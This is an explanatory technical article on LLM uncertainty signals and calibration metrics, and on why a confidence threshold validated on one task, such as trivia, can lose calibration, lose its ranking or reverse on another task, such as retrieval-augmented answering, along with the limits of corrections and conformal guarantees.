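# Why an uncertainty signal validated on one task can mislead on another

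## What an uncertainty signal is and how one is validated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Researchers have therefore looked for uncertainty signals, which are numbers computed from the model itself that indicate how much to trust a given answer. Reversing the sign of an uncertainty signal gives a confidence score. The most common use is abstention, in which a system withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold.

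Teams usually choose the threshold by running the model on questions with known answers. Suppose a team does this with trivia questions, which the model answers from memory. The team records how probable the model made the words of each answer, finds that nearly every answer above a certain value is right, and sets the threshold there. Later the team adds a search step that fetches passages from a document collection, and the model has to answer from those passages, but the threshold stays the same. Then the search returns a passage that lacks the fact needed to answer the question. The model fills in the answer from what it learned in training and gives the words high probability, so the answer passes the threshold even though nothing in the passage supports it.

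*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) tested perplexity as an uncertainty score for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from fetched documents. Perplexity is high when the words of an answer are on average improbable. With adequate passages, an answer containing a planted unsupported detail had higher perplexity than a supported answer in 81 to 91% of comparisons. With only the single top passage, the figure fell to about 29% for one combination of model and dataset and to 20% for another, so the unsupported answers usually looked safer. Each combination had only 100 answers, and in the worse one only seven were supported. Its confidence interval is therefore wide, from 7 to 40%, but lies entirely below the 50% expected by chance. Adding a second passage brought both combinations back to about 75%.

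### The families of signal

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities over an answer $s$ to a question $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer, or in logarithms

$$\log p(s \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

Every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so many implementations divide it by the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) remark in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the division works in practice but has little theory behind it.

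Token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, so a model that is certain of France's capital may still split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same. A small classifier puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The method then adds up the probability within each group and computes the entropy over groups, $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, which is zero when every sample has the same meaning and grows as the meanings spread out. In a toy example from the paper that introduced the method, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 after the two versions of Paris are merged. A cruder method ignores the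 probabilities and counts what share of the samples agree with the answer given.

Other signals come from asking the model how likely it is to be right. Stated confidence is the percentage a model writes when prompted for one. P(True), a method from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), shows the model a question with a proposed answer and takes the probability it gives to the option "True". The same paper describes training models to output P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has any particular answer to judge. The training targets came from sampling 30 answers to each trivia question, so a question with 20 correct answers had a target of two thirds.

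A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing text) and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. The probe in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses activations from the final layer. Fitting a probe does not change the model, unlike training P(IK), which adjusted the whole model.

Trusting any of these signals requires an assumption. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state two of these assumptions in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Agreement among samples is informative if the spread of a model's answers reflects its degree of belief, and stated confidence is informative if the model can introspect accurately and express the result in well-chosen numbers. Neither assumption is safe, given the findings of *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*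 (2026). It found that separate samples often repeat the same error, which produces high agreement on a wrong answer. It also found that rewording the request for a percentage, with the answer held fixed, changed stated confidence enough to flip decisions at a threshold.

### Testing a signal

Take a model that has answered five questions:

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes |
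| B | 0.90 | yes |
| C | 0.85 | no |
| D | 0.80 | yes |
| E | 0.70 | no |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and in five of them the correct answer has the higher confidence; the exception is D against C. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count half, which gives the general formula in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026):

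$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-),$$

where $c^+$ is the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer and $c^-$ that of a wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5 the signal has reversed, and higher confidence goes with more errors. The percentages in the retrieval experiment were AUROCs too, with supported and unsupported answers in place of correct and wrong ones.

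Calibration compares the numbers themselves with what happened. Average confidence in the table is 0.84 and the share of correct answers is 0.60, a gap of 0.24. With more data one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Papers compute expected calibration error (ECE) differently (ten bins of equal width, ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, or twenty bins with the gaps squared), so values from different papers are hard to compare.

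A system can also use an uncertainty signal to decide which answers to withhold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. A threshold of 0.90 lets through only A and B, so coverage is 40% and selective accuracy is 100%. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raises coverage to 80% and reduces selective accuracy to 75%. If the system answers every question, accuracy is 60%. Varying the threshold across its full range traces a curve of selective accuracy against coverage. If the signal is consistently useful, accuracy rises as coverage falls. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) plots error against coverage instead.

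A signal can order answers well but be badly calibrated. Subtracting 0.24 from every confidence in the table leaves the AUROC at 5/6 and removes the average gap, but a threshold of 0.80 then withholds all five answers. A signal can also be well calibrated but fail to order answers. Matta and colleagues describe one that always outputs the model's overall accuracy, here 0.60. Its calibration error is exactly zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every answer the same confidence.

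Real signals can also rank well while being poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia, yet its AUROC was higher on arithmetic (0.928) than on trivia (0.864). However, its probabilities on tasks other than trivia were often far off, mostly too low. Its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194. This score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, so it penalises bad calibration as well as bad ranking. When they added arithmetic and other tasks to the training data, the Brier score fell to 0.042, while AUROC rose only to 0.987. Someone who looked only at the original AUROC would have missed the poor calibration.

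Calibration also depends on both the signal and the set of questions. Matta and colleagues give the extreme example of a perfectly calibrated signal evaluated only on questions the model got wrong, where every confidence above zero is too high. Selecting questions by topic or difficulty also disrupts calibration, but less severely. A change in the share of correct answers changes the results of applying a given threshold, even when the signal ranks answers as well as before.

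### Four properties a signal may be tracking

These tests need a label for every answer. For trivia the label is "right" or "wrong", which doesn't distinguish between the different ways an answer can be untrustworthy, even though they have different remedies. The discussion below uses four properties, and for each there is a question where that property is the only problem.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its trained weights, without consulting a document. Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The question is clear, has one answer (Idaho), and looks like any other quiz question, so the only thing the model could lack is the fact itself. Their largest model's P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 18%. With a score that low, a system that can't look up the answer should withhold its response.

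An answer has support from documents when the text supplied with the question backs it. Suppose a system must answer from an encyclopedia. A reader asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, the search returns an article on Victorian railways, and the model writes "George Eliot". The answer is correct and the model had good reason to be confident, but the reader can't use the article to check it, so the system should search again. A score can also depend on supplied documents as well as on what the model remembers. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall to the rodeo question raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%. The rise makes sense, since the article contains the answer. It also means that a 50% threshold would have withheld the answer before the article was added and released it afterward, with the model's weights unchanged.

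Ambiguity causes trouble when a question is too unclear to answer. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Who is the president of this country?" No amount of knowledge can settle this, so the system should ask which country is meant. The word "ambiguity" also covers clear questions with several valid answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a request for an animal that lives in the desert. Repeated samples might give camel, scorpion and fennec fox, but this disagreement is harmless and the system should simply answer.

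An input is familiar if it resembles the data developers used to build the model or the signal. Suppose the trivia-tuned system receives a nurse's handover note in ward shorthand and a question about the potassium level recorded there. The question is clear, the note contains the answer, and the model may well answer correctly. But nobody has checked the confidence score on such notes, so nobody knows how often answers scored 0.9 are right. The cautious choice is to pass the case to a human. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) mentions robots that request human guidance when the uncertainty of the language model steering them is high.

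Other papers use slightly different categories. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) pairs ambiguous input with clarifying questions and missing knowledge with retrieval. It also covers the randomness of sampling, which it addresses by changing the sampling settings. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates underspecified questions, which need more information from the user, from questions beyond the model's ability, which may need a tool. Retrieval and withholding are compatible responses to a knowledge gap, since a system can retrieve when it has something to search and withhold when it doesn't. The properties can also interfere with one another. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), adding retrieved text made models less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

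A single confidence score does not show which response is appropriate. When the score is 0.3, the right response might be to give no answer, search again, ask a clarifying question or consult a colleague.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Much of the literature uses an older distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being predicted, so no training removes it. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate epistemic uncertainty with the seventh decimal of the square root of 2, which GPT-4o mini got wrong, and aleatoric uncertainty with tomorrow's temperature.

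Missing parametric knowledge is a fairly clear case of epistemic uncertainty, but the other properties are harder to classify as epistemic or aleatoric. Hou and colleagues count the unclear question about the president as aleatoric, because even a perfect model could not tell which country the user meant. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) respond in *Position* that a system able to ask the user can reduce this uncertainty, which makes it look epistemic. Several valid answers are hardly noise either, since they differ in meaning, as Goloburda and colleagues observe. When a passage lacks the needed fact, another search may supply it, but the gap was in the passage, and the model may already have known the fact.

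Researchers disagree about whether "epistemic" uncertainty means unfamiliarity. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one school that defines it as distance from the training data, another that defines it as disagreement among the models that could fit the data, and a third that defines it by how many such models remain. In their example, a learner has two candidate models left, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum under the disagreement definition but close to zero under the counting definition. In experiments they cite, scores designed to capture epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately failed to distinguish them well, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) judges these two categories insufficient for language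 models and proposes four dimensions, each of which may involve either kind of uncertainty or both.

### Construct validity

Psychologists encountered a version of this problem long ago. An anxiety questionnaire yields a number, but anxiety can't be observed directly to check that number. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained the term shortly after a committee on psychological testing introduced it. Uncertainty signals raise a closely similar problem, because anyone with an answer key can check whether an answer is correct, but whether the model knows the answer has to be inferred.

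In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned the idea into a procedure. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* describes how researchers measure two or more distinct traits by two or more methods, such as ratings by parents, peers and teachers, and tabulate how the measurements agree. If the traits are shyness and aggression, parents' ratings of shyness should correlate with teachers' ratings of shyness (convergent validity) and less with ratings of aggression (discriminant validity). If parents' ratings of the two traits correlate more strongly with each other than parents' and teachers' ratings of shyness do, the ratings reflect the parents more than the children.

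*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted these checks to 56 AI benchmarks and 53 models. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a well-known test of social bias, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a scoring format resembled each other more than benchmarks that shared a concept. Uncertainty signals can also resemble each other because they share a method. Semantic entropy and simple agreement both start from repeated samples of one model, so an answer has weaker support when those two concur than when, for example, simple agreement and a probe do.

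Kadavath and colleagues ran what amounts to a discriminant check on P(IK). They worried that it might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than what the particular model knows. So they took two models of equal size with different training data and looked at the questions only one of them got right. On questions that only model A could answer, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B could answer, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. In both cases the model that could answer had the higher average, so the score carries some information about the individual model. But the differences are only 0.05 to 0.07, and general difficulty may still explain much of what P(IK) measures.

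Applied to the four properties, the Campbell-Fiske approach implies a grid with a row for each signal and a column for each property. Each cell asks how well the signal separates answers that differ in that property and, as far as possible, in nothing else. A pure signal of parametric knowledge would have a high AUROC in the first column and about 0.5 in the rest. The experiments described so far fill in this much:

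| Signal | Parametric knowledge | Support from documents | Ambiguity | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples (Matta and colleagues) | 0.825 | – | – | – |
| P(True) (Matta and colleagues) | 0.596 | – | – | – |
| Stated confidence (Matta and colleagues) | 0.559 | – | – | – |
| P(IK) (Kadavath and colleagues) | 0.864 | – | – | – |
| Perplexity (Ansari and Agrahari) | – | 0.81–0.91 with adequate passages; 0.20 and 0.285 in two cases with one passage | – | – |

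The rows come from different models and questions, so they do not rank the signals. The 0.81–0.91 results also do not show whether perplexity was detecting false answers or unsupported ones. A model planted the errors in those answers by changing a detail such as a name, date or number, joining separately retrieved facts into a relation the passages do not support, or adding a plausible detail absent from them. Changing a name or date usually makes an answer false as well as unsupported, and the other two edits may do so. The first column is hard to interpret for a different reason. A trivia test supplies no documents, uses questions with one clear answer, and draws them from the same source as the tuning questions, so three of the four properties hardly vary. A signal that measures only knowledge could reach an AUROC of 0.86 on such a test, and so could one that reacts to all four properties.

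## What must stay the same for a score to keep its meaning

Three numbers determine how well a confidence threshold works on a given task. The base rate $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are correct before the system withholds any. A share $t$ of the correct answers has confidence above the threshold, and so does a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Selective accuracy is then

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

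The numerator is the share of questions that receive a correct answer, and the denominator is coverage.

Answering everything gives an accuracy of $p$, so the threshold helps only if the fraction is larger than $p$. Dividing both sides by $p$ and multiplying out gives $t > pt+(1-p)f$. Subtracting $pt$ leaves $(1-p)t > (1-p)f$, which is just $t>f$. The base rate has dropped out, so it has no bearing on whether thresholding helps. It does affect how good the result is, which is easiest to see in odds:

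$$\frac{\text{correct answers given}}{\text{wrong answers given}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

Here is one threshold on four invented tasks:

| Task | $p$ | $t$ | $f$ | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 58% | 83% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 36% | 44% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 93% | 61% |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 50% |

In task A, the model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The threshold releases 480 of those correct answers and 100 of the 400 wrong ones, so 83% of released answers are correct. A team that tuned its threshold on this task might well promise users that accuracy. Task B has harder questions, and the model answers only 200 of 1,000 correctly. With the same $t$ and $f$, the system releases 160 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so 44% of released answers are correct. That is much better than the 20% it would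 get by answering everything, but users who expected 83% will be badly misled.

In task C, the system withholds 30 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and accuracy rises from 60% to 61%. In task D, it withholds 360 correct answers and 160 wrong ones. Half of the remaining answers are wrong, and the team would have done better without the threshold.

### Three grades of failure

In task B, the score loses calibration. It ranks answers as well as before, but a given value no longer corresponds to the same chance of being right. In task C, the score loses its ranking ability because correct and wrong answers get nearly the same scores, and in task D the ranking reverses. If we know only which side of the threshold each answer fell on, the AUROC is $(1+t-f)/2$, which is 0.775 for tasks A and B, 0.525 for C and 0.40 for D.

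Resetting the threshold can repair lost calibration, but it lowers coverage. To get back to 83% accuracy among released answers in task B, the team needs a threshold that correct answers pass at about 19 times the rate of wrong ones, whereas a ratio of 3.2 was enough in task A. A stricter threshold that released 40% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones would achieve this, with coverage of about 10%. The team needs labelled answers from task B to find out whether the highest scores separate correct answers from wrong ones this well.

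Changing the threshold can't repair lost ranking, because $t$ and $f$ are close together at every threshold. One pair of values isn't enough to show that ranking is lost. A good signal with the threshold set far too low could also produce the numbers in task C, which is a reason to look at the whole curve. If the signal is reversed, the team can release the answers below the threshold instead, which in task D gives 360 correct answers out of 520, or 69%. But the team has to know that the signal has reversed, and if the same system also receives questions like those in task A, the team has to be able to tell the two kinds of question apart.

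*SCOPE* (2026) reports a nearly pure case of lost calibration in real data. It uses a language model as a judge that picks the better of two answers and abstains when uncertain. A threshold set for a 10% error rate on RewardBench, a fairly easy set of such comparisons, gave error rates of 15 to 20% on two harder sets. Thresholds set on the harder sets were too cautious on RewardBench, giving error rates of 3.5 to 6.7%.

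The formula explains most of this. The 14-billion-parameter judge was right 87.4% of the time on RewardBench and 76.6% on MT-Bench, one of the harder sets. Its coverage and error rate on RewardBench imply $t\approx0.92$ and $f\approx0.69$. If only the base rate changes, the formula predicts an error rate of 18.7% on MT-Bench, close to the measured 18.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, it predicts 13.9%, but the measured rate was 15.7%, so something besides the base rate probably changed too.

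Reversal also occurs in practice, even on tasks where the model is usually right. *SCOPE* tested agreement among five sampled verdicts as one possible confidence score. On MT-Bench, the smaller judge's majority verdict was right 84% of the time, but the agreement score's AUROC was 0.413, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) describes a check for reversal that needs only 200 labelled questions. It fits a logistic curve from confidence to correctness and uses the sign of the slope, which is negative when higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. On audio questions, the slope for agreement among samples was negative for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and positive for MiniCPM-o 4.5. Both models had the same questions and method, so the reversal is specific to the combination of one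 model with one kind of input. It may be slight, because Gemini's scores on these questions were near or below chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

### How pooling hides the difference

Papers often merge several tasks and report one AUROC, which can make a useless signal look good. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from each of two tasks, getting 90 right on the easy task and 30 on the hard one. The signal gives every easy question a confidence of 0.9 and every hard question 0.4. Within each task, right and wrong answers get the same confidence, so each task's AUROC is 0.5.

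After merging, there are 120 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, which form 9,600 pairs. Of these, 6,300 (90 × 70) pair a correct answer on the easy task with a wrong answer on the hard task, and the correct answer has the higher score. Another 3,000 pairs come from the same task and tie, so they count as 1,500. The pooled AUROC is therefore 7,800/9,600, or 0.81. Abstaining below a threshold of 0.5 also looks effective, since it raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, but only by excluding every question in the hard task.

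An uncertainty signal that only distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones can still be useful if users send the same mixture of easy and hard questions as in the validation data, but it becomes useless when all their questions come from one of those tasks.

Ghinassi and colleagues found the same effect in their own results. Accuracy on the four parts of their benchmark ranged from roughly 40% to over 80%. With MiniCPM's answers, one form of stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.698 when the parts were pooled, but 0.656 when AUROC was averaged over the parts. A combined score that they propose rose from 0.650 to 0.660, which put it ahead of stated confidence. In *HalluPrism* (2026), which tests models that read images, knowing only which dataset an item came from gave an AUROC of 0.976. Adding the model's confidence raised it to 0.986, so a reader who saw only the higher figure could easily credit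 the confidence score with nearly all of it.

A single trivia test may have this problem on a smaller scale, since it mixes easy topics with hard ones.

### Measurements of calibration under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured the loss of calibration in image classifiers when test images were distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. The correct labels stayed the same. The methods it compared included temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data.

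Temperature scaling gave low calibration error on clean or slightly distorted images, but the error grew considerably as distortion increased. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best under heavy distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In a simpler test with handwritten digits, most methods still made confident predictions on images from an entirely different dataset.

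*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) later found that older vision models still become more overconfident as images shift, but newer ones tend to start out underconfident on familiar images, and their calibration error falls under shift. Some of that improvement may come from two errors cancelling, because a drop in accuracy brings an underconfident model's accuracy closer to its stated confidence. Temperature scaling has not improved. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted its constant on clear satellite images and tested it on images with added cloud, and one model's calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403.

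Calibration in language models transfers partially between tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The models' calibration also improved on science questions and trivia, though gaps between confidence and accuracy remained. These tests are harder than blurring an image in one respect, because the task changes as well as the input. Blurring doesn't change what counts as an error, but a system that moves from trivia to answering from documents can also fail by giving an unsupported answer.

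### Correcting for a new base rate or new inputs

If only the base rate has changed, which statisticians call label shift, a short formula can correct the probabilities. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give the example of a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. For uncertainty signals, the assumption is that correct answers have the same distribution of scores on the old and new tasks, and that the distribution for wrong answers is also unchanged, so $t$ and $f$ stay fixed at every threshold.

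Let $c$ be a calibrated confidence on the old task, $p$ the old base rate and $q$ the new one. The corrected confidence, in the form given by Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, is

$$c'=\frac{\frac{q}{p}\,c}{\frac{q}{p}\,c+\frac{1-q}{1-p}\,(1-c)}.$$

For the move from task A to task B, $p=0.6$ and $q=0.2$, so a confidence of 0.83 becomes 0.44, which matches the table. An answer needs a confidence of about 0.97 on task A's scale to have an 83% chance of being right in task B.

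The correction requires the new base rate, which a team can estimate from a small labelled sample. An algorithm can also estimate it from unlabelled data, but it requires calibrated probabilities, which Alexandari and colleagues point out modern neural networks don't produce. Tasche gives a test of the assumption that only the base rate has changed. Such a change doesn't affect the AUROC, so a real change in AUROC rules out the assumption, though an unchanged AUROC doesn't confirm it.

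A different correction deals with covariate shift, a change in the inputs. Suppose 80% of the answers a system releases in testing are about geography and 20% about sport, with 90% of the geography answers and 60% of the sport answers correct. Accuracy is 84%. If the proportions swap once the system is in use, accuracy falls to 66%. The team can calculate this without labelling any new answers, by giving each geography answer in the test set a quarter of its original weight and each sport answer four times its original weight.

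This works if accuracy within each subject carries over and if the test set contains every kind of question that users will ask. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) states the second condition for both corrections, which is that the new data must not include anything with zero probability in the old data. This is a serious obstacle for the trivia team that adds a search step, because none of its test questions came with a passage and so there are no such examples to reweight.

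Neither correction works when the link between score and correctness changes. Tasks C and D have the same base rate as task A, so $q/p=1$ and the formula returns every confidence unchanged. Reweighting inputs doesn't help either if the same kind of input with the same score now has a different chance of being answered correctly. There is a proof that ambiguous questions can weaken the link when the score is the spread of sampled answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from mathematics questions. One version of its method relies on the relation between token probability and agreement among answers. That version was well calibrated on matched data, but it did worse than raw token probabilities when moved from one mathematics dataset to another.

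A team can't detect such a change from unlabelled scores, even if it also knows the base rate. In task D, 60% of answers are correct and 48% of scores are above the threshold. With the same base rate, $t=0.6$ and $f=0.3$ would also put 48% of scores above the threshold, but selective accuracy would be 75% instead of task D's 50%. Podkopaev and Ramdas call reasoning about uncertainty on new data "hopeless" without some information about the type of shift.

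### Calibration across many groups

Another approach is to calibrate for several tasks in advance. Suppose a system gives all 200 questions from the pooling example a confidence of 0.6, which is its overall accuracy. It is then perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is 0.3 too low on the easy task and 0.3 too high on the hard one. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. Among a group's answers with confidence $v$, the share that are correct must be close to $v$. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to language models.

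If the collection consists of the easy and the hard task, the constant scores have to become 0.9 for the easy task and 0.3 for the hard one. The scores are then also calibrated on any new mixture of the two tasks, because each score equals the accuracy on its own task. But the AUROC within each task is still 0.5.

Calibrating on a collection of tasks gives no guarantee for tasks outside it. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method that certifies the opening part of a chain of reasoning as free of errors. When calibrated on arithmetic with a target of 5% errors, the method let through 14.8% on school maths word problems. The paper concludes that calibrating by group can help when the groups are known beforehand and recognisable in use, but does not solve distribution shift in general.

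Groups also matter for abstention. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five datasets on which classifiers rely on misleading cues. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead and then fail on untreated patients.

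Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. On three datasets, including the X-rays, the group's accuracy rose over some ranges of the threshold and fell over others. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. Both groups gained, but the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

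Jones and colleagues explain this with margins. An answer's margin is its confidence if it is correct and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong, so abstaining below a confidence threshold removes the answers with margins closest to zero. They proved that as the threshold rises, selective accuracy rises steadily if it started at 50% or more and falls steadily if it started lower. The proof assumes that the margin distribution is symmetric and left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave up to the mean. The normal distribution meets both conditions.

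If margins are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, an abstention threshold of 1 raises accuracy from 69% to 82%. With a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation, that threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%.

This account of hard tasks differs from label shift, under which accuracy can fall from 60% to 20% while $t$ and $f$ stay the same, so the threshold remains useful. If the whole distribution of margins shifts left instead, the same fall in accuracy also reverses the signal. The theorem can't be used to tell which happens on a given task, because it assumes symmetry. A model that writes short answers could be wrong 80% of the time and still give most of its wrong answers low confidence. The agreement score in *SCOPE* departs from the theorem in the other direction, since its AUROC is below 0.5 even though accuracy is 84%.

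Jones and colleagues also trained classifiers to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst. Raising the threshold then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy, but the method needs group labels during training.

### Conformal guarantees and exchangeability

Conformal prediction has a mathematical guarantee that holds even with a poor score. On a multiple-choice test, it can produce a list of options that contains the right one at least 90% of the time, though a bad model produces longer lists. The method takes 99 calibration questions and scores each as one minus the probability the model gave to the right option. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new question, the method scores every option the same way and keeps those that score no higher than the cutoff. The right option's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 99 old scores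 and itself, and the option stays on the list in 90 of those positions.

The step that treats all places as equally likely requires exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Like other certified abstention policies, *SCOPE* uses the same argument to bound the share of errors among the judgments it releases. If new questions come from a different source, the new number is no longer equally likely to fall in each place, and the proof fails.

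*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much of the guarantee can be lost. The bound uses the total variation distance $d$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent data with all calibration points drawn from one distribution, the loss is at most $2d-d^2$. A distance of 0.05 can reduce a 90% guarantee to about 80%, and a distance of 0.5 can reduce it to 15%. Trivia questions and questions with documents are so easy to tell apart that $d$ is practically 1, which leaves no guarantee. But a sharper version of the bound compares only the scores, so very different tasks can share a guarantee if their scores are distributed alike.

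So the guarantee can also fail on identical questions. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark with a 90% target. They changed only the numerical precision of each model's weights and the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens its probabilities. When calibration and the final test used the same settings, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst case 50.8%. The effect varied a good deal between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the lists longer than necessary.

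A transferred threshold can also make a model answer too few questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) moved a threshold between two multiple-choice benchmarks, and one model answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was calibrated on the benchmark being tested. When the researchers moved a threshold between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of open factual questions, the system answered nothing, even after they added examples from the new set.

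Recalibrating on the new task restores the guarantee, but the score may still be unable to separate right answers from wrong ones there. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a filter that splits an answer written from reference documents into separate claims and deletes those with low scores. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share of filtered answers without errors fell well below the target. Including enough false claims in the calibration data too raised the share again. But the new threshold was so strict that the filter deleted every claim in many more answers, and an empty answer counts as free of errors.

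## Ambiguous questions: a proof and controlled experiments

The question of which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes has one correct answer, insulin, but a request for a type 2 diabetes medication has several, including metformin and the sulfonylureas. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) use a pair of questions like this to introduce a weakness in signals that measure the spread of a model's answers, such as semantic entropy. Variation in a model's answers to the first question reflects a lack of knowledge, but its answers to the second may vary because several are correct. The relationship between score and correctness therefore differs between the two questions, and adjusting for a new base rate or reweighting the inputs can't fix that.

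Their argument concerns clear questions with several valid answers. (Questions too unclear to answer distort the same signals in a different way.) It treats the truth and the model's output as two probability distributions over answers, with answers that mean the same grouped together. Write $r(y)$ for the true probability of answer $y$ and $m(y)$ for the model's. The model's average log loss, or cross-entropy, then splits in two:

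$$-\sum_y r(y)\log m(y)=\underbrace{-\sum_y r(y)\log r(y)}_{\text{entropy of the true answers}}+\underbrace{\sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{m(y)}}_{\text{divergence of the model from the truth}}.$$

The entropy term depends only on the question, so no model can reduce it. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and grows as the mismatch increases. Tomov and colleagues use this divergence to measure the model's epistemic uncertainty.

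### When there is one right answer

If only one answer is right, the true distribution has zero entropy, and the divergence is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to that answer. Two theorems relate this divergence to the entropy of the model's own answers.

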